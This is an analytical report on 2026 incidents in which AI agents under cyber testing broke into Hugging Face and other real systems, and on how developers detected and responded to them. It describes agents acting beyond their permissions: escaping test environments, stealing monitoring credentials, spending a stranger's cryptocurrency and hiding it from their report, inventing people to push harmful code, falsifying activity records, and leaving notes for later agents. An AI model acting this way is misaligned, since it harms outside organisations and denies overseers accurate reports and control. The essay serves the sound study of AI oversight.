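Hugging Face could have reacted sooner. Several of its security systems raised signals during the attack, but nobody connected them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The attack happened mostly over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. Friction also slowed the investigation. Commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face had to run a freely available model on its own computers.

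The defenders deserve only part of the credit for ending the attack, because it was already slowing when Hugging Face cut the agents off. The agents carried out 7,677 recorded actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say much of this decline happened because many of the agents' test runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators they identified, and because the agents weren't finding what they wanted.

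### What OpenAI had seen

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. In late May, an internal team saw one agent communicating with others and some agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a test of cyber skills, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, another alert led staff to a serious break-in. They took the service offline that day, closed the gaps they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents regained internet access the next day.

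OpenAI had therefore noticed something three times without recognising how serious it was. Staff saw a security flaw and repaired it, much as NASA officials had seen a problem with seals. The leaders of the July response did not realise that the agents were working together, although colleagues had seen signs of this in May. OpenAI lacked a way to get the information to someone who would understand it and could stop the tests.

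On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later, OpenAI received an alert about its agents, but the alert concerned a break-in at OpenAI itself. Investigators then found stolen Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, the two companies compared their findings and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

During the break-in at OpenAI, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Those credentials might have been especially useful to an AI that wanted to stay hidden. Monitoring protects much less if an attacker can reach the monitor through the same weakness that let it in.

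Stopping the agents took longer than identifying them. OpenAI began blocking the test on 20 July, and by 23 July its staff had reported that all work with the responsible family of models had stopped. They later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI had recognised the threat. The model ran on OpenAI's own computers, so the company did not need anyone outside to agree to the shutdown.

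OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. Doing so might have prevented the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the current version of the monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had by then used the incident to improve the system's detection of this kind of behaviour, so it might do less well against an unfamiliar kind of attack.

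### Incidents that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems.

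Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and believed this was true. The models mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise, although one continued after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

These cases support the sceptics' third premise as stated, because each step left something a defender could notice. The records were complete enough for Anthropic to find all three incidents within two days of starting to look. But for up to three months, neither Anthropic nor the victims had looked closely enough to find them, and Anthropic started looking only because another company had been embarrassed.

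OpenAI was also slow to report an incident involving an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The incident happened on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. The company knew for at least ten days before reporting it, so slow detection explains only part of the delay. Google confirmed a May incident in September.

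By early October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, describes a model that ran out of funds for a programming task and spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet. The model left this out of its report, so a developer who relied on that report would have missed it.

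On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint says that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. No court has tested these claims, and not all of the 80 were necessarily successful attacks. If the claims are right, OpenAI publicly reported only about a third of the incidents it had noticed.

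### Strangers who refused to help

AISI had its own incident while running a cyber test 122 times with seven models. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

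AISI then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them, going back to 25 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused to approve the code. A member of the public who suspected it was harmful opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

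This is the closest of these cases to the emailed-order scenario, because the agent was using text to make strangers do something for it, and they didn't. The maintainer could reject the code without knowing that an AI had written it or what it was for. Similarly, in one of Anthropic's incidents, a model published a harmful software package on a public site, and the site's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour, without anyone having identified the author. These cases give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's hope that ordinary precautions will work against an unknown attacker.

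But an hour was long enough for the package to run on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. AISI wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being vigilant. One maintainer's refusal is also weak evidence of how often such requests succeed. If nine out of ten maintainers would refuse, an agent that approached 20 of them independently would still have an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one to agree.

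The dates reflect less well on defenders as a group. AISI's agents began their unsanctioned activity four days after OpenAI's public disclosure and two days after Anthropic had stopped its own cyber tests. AISI exists to find dangerous behaviour in AI, yet it changed its practice only after its own incident. It admits that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI adds in its account of the same test that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet.

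### Why the record looks better than it may be

The table compares how long it took the organisation running the AI to recognise each incident.

| Incident | Began | Recognised | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest Anthropic incident | April | 24 July | about three months |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | at least six weeks |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | nine days |
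| AISI's test runs | 25 July | 28 July | three days |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | 20 September | minutes, according to California |

The delays fall from months to minutes. Some of this improvement is probably real, because the companies were watching their agents much more closely by September. But the table might look similar even if nothing had improved. An April incident could take five months to discover and still appear in a list drawn up in December, while a September incident that took as long would be missing because nobody would have found it yet. A fair comparison would have to wait until the September incidents had been open to discovery for as long as the April ones.

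The public record has a more general selection problem because it contains only incidents that somebody noticed. Calculating a detection rate would require the total number of incidents, including those nobody noticed. Eighty known incidents might be nearly all that happened or a small fraction. An increase in reports could mean that agents are misbehaving more often, that defenders are getting better at finding misbehavior, or that companies have become more willing to admit it.

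AISI came closer to a full count because it examined every run of one test. It reported that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, under unusual conditions, with the model's cyber safeguards switched off and some tasks accidentally made harder. That figure measures how often the model misbehaved, and we can't derive a detection rate from it. The alert that started the investigation came from one test system, and AISI then stopped all the runs, so we can't tell whether the monitoring would have caught the others later.

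A developer can estimate how many incidents it is missing by searching twice, as biologists do when they count fish. Suppose live monitoring detects 20 incidents, and a later review of the same records finds 30, including ten of those 20. Monitoring therefore detected a third of the incidents that the review found. If it also detected a third of all incidents, the total is three times 20, or 60. The two searches found 40 different incidents, so another 20 would remain undiscovered.

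The estimate assumes that the second search is no more likely to miss the incidents that the first one missed than to miss any others. That may be true of accidents, but both searches would probably miss an AI that hid its activity well, and the estimate would then be too low. Staged attacks avoid part of this problem because the developer knows how many it has staged, although its staff may not think of the methods a hostile AI would use.

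### Agents without a long-term plan

None of these agents was shown to be pursuing a patient plan for a catastrophe. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer would mark their test. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. The effort was wasted because the scorer did not make the check that worried them. Anthropic likewise found no evidence that any model in its incidents had a goal of its own, and AISI's agents were trying to complete their assigned task.

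The agents were also very noisy. Those in the July attack sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and the earlier agents overloaded a service until it failed. An AI that wanted to avoid attention would have done neither, so these cases are weak evidence that defenders would notice the patient AI Yudkowsky describes. They are better evidence about the clumsy early attackers titotal expects, although these agents were trying to pass a test and had not misjudged their chances of taking over.

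The agents practised some deception. At least a fifth of those that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own activity, and about 7 per cent of the records contained small successful alterations. In the cases the investigators saw, the alterations were meant to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But investigators use the same records to find out what an agent has done, so falsifying them for any reason could make an incident harder to detect.

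The test conditions also make the incidents a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter such behaviour. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack the test infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software its customers use. Those protections might not restrain an AI hiding hostile aims, but they seem to work on one just trying too hard to finish a task.

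### What each side passed on

In 2026, some of what AI agents learned outlasted the individual agents. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and within a day agents had rebuilt the means of communication that staff had just removed. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain access. One of AISI's agents left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Deleting every copy of an agent after a failure is therefore not enough if the copies have been leaving notes for one another.

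OpenAI may also have taught its agents some of this behaviour by accident. The model mainly responsible for the July attack was in training in May and June, when agents were already communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The training sometimes rewarded models for using such methods to complete a task, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use them later. Each violation that defenders missed could therefore have made further violations more likely.

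Defenders also passed on lessons quickly once somebody went public. In less than three weeks, Hugging Face's announcement that it had been a victim contributed to the discovery or disclosure of several other incidents. It helped OpenAI identify its own agents four days later. OpenAI's statement then led Anthropic to discover three break-ins within three days, and Anthropic urged other developers to search their records. On 4 August, two outside testing organisations reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had tried to compromise outside systems in July and had sometimes succeeded (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

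Karnofsky's argument would weaken if AI systems reported one another, and the July attack provides a little evidence on whether they do. Some agents called the attack unethical and refused to join, and some tried to prevent the transfer of private data, but their refusals did not alert OpenAI. During the busiest part of the attack, more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the message board quickly joined in. Some copies of a hostile AI might therefore refuse to help it, but defenders could not count on those copies to warn them.

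After the incident, OpenAI began monitoring the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Automatic alerts now page staff when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring should raise c in the s/(s + c) formula, and the 30-minute rule is meant to ensure that staff act on a capture.

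An incident on 20 September tested these changes. California's complaint alleges that an agent got out of its test environment during a training run and used an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI detected this within minutes. The run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. If this is accurate, OpenAI had become much better at noticing than in May, but was still slow to act. On their busiest day, the agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out about 320 recorded actions an hour, so a two-hour delay can matter a great deal.

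### Pauses and restarts

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up something valuable in response to the incidents, so Yudkowsky and Soares's phrase "a collective shrug" does not describe their reaction well. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned training run, which it described as costly. In August it also moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to security work, according to one source in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, which relays a Reuters investigation. Anthropic temporarily halted some training and reorganised its security work, according to an AI-written summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

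The same Reuters investigation gives the other side some support. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's executives and board, and according to the Romanian headline, such warnings went back years. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access. The concerns included outsiders stealing information, so staff were not predicting the July attack. But the warnings suggest that the company moved engineers on that scale only after a public failure.

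The pauses were also short. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. After the incident of 20 September, it announced a broader pause in training, testing and other work in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. By December AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so either the pause had ended or OpenAI had largely finished the model before the pause began.

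OpenAI came closest of any company to meeting Sabien's challenge in *Takeover Not Required* when it shelved a finished model because of how it might behave. But it had a successor within months, and it made the decision before customers had the model, when it is easiest to withhold it. None of the responses shows whether a company or government would withdraw a system that hospitals and power companies already relied on.

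Public authorities moved more slowly than the companies and focused mostly on what had already happened. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve documents. California's lawsuit, filed four months after the attack, asks the court to order changes and impose civil penalties. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and argues that the suit singles it out for a risk that all the large developers face. On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary, so any of them can ignore it when a pause becomes expensive.

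The companies extended their monitoring within weeks, which better fits the sceptics' view that defenders learn. They had much more trouble shutting down after an alarm and keeping work stopped once they believed they had repaired the fault, which better fits the opposing view that defenders delay.

It is also unclear whether the defenders fixed the cause. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators wrote on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, that it might be the last one people get. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at the company and did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's plans to prevent another. In November, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would examine its internal systems, although one of them, Apollo Research, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance. METR wants independent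 investigators to establish why a model misbehaved and whether the developer's remedy would work. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, whereas OpenAI's first training pause lasted two weeks.
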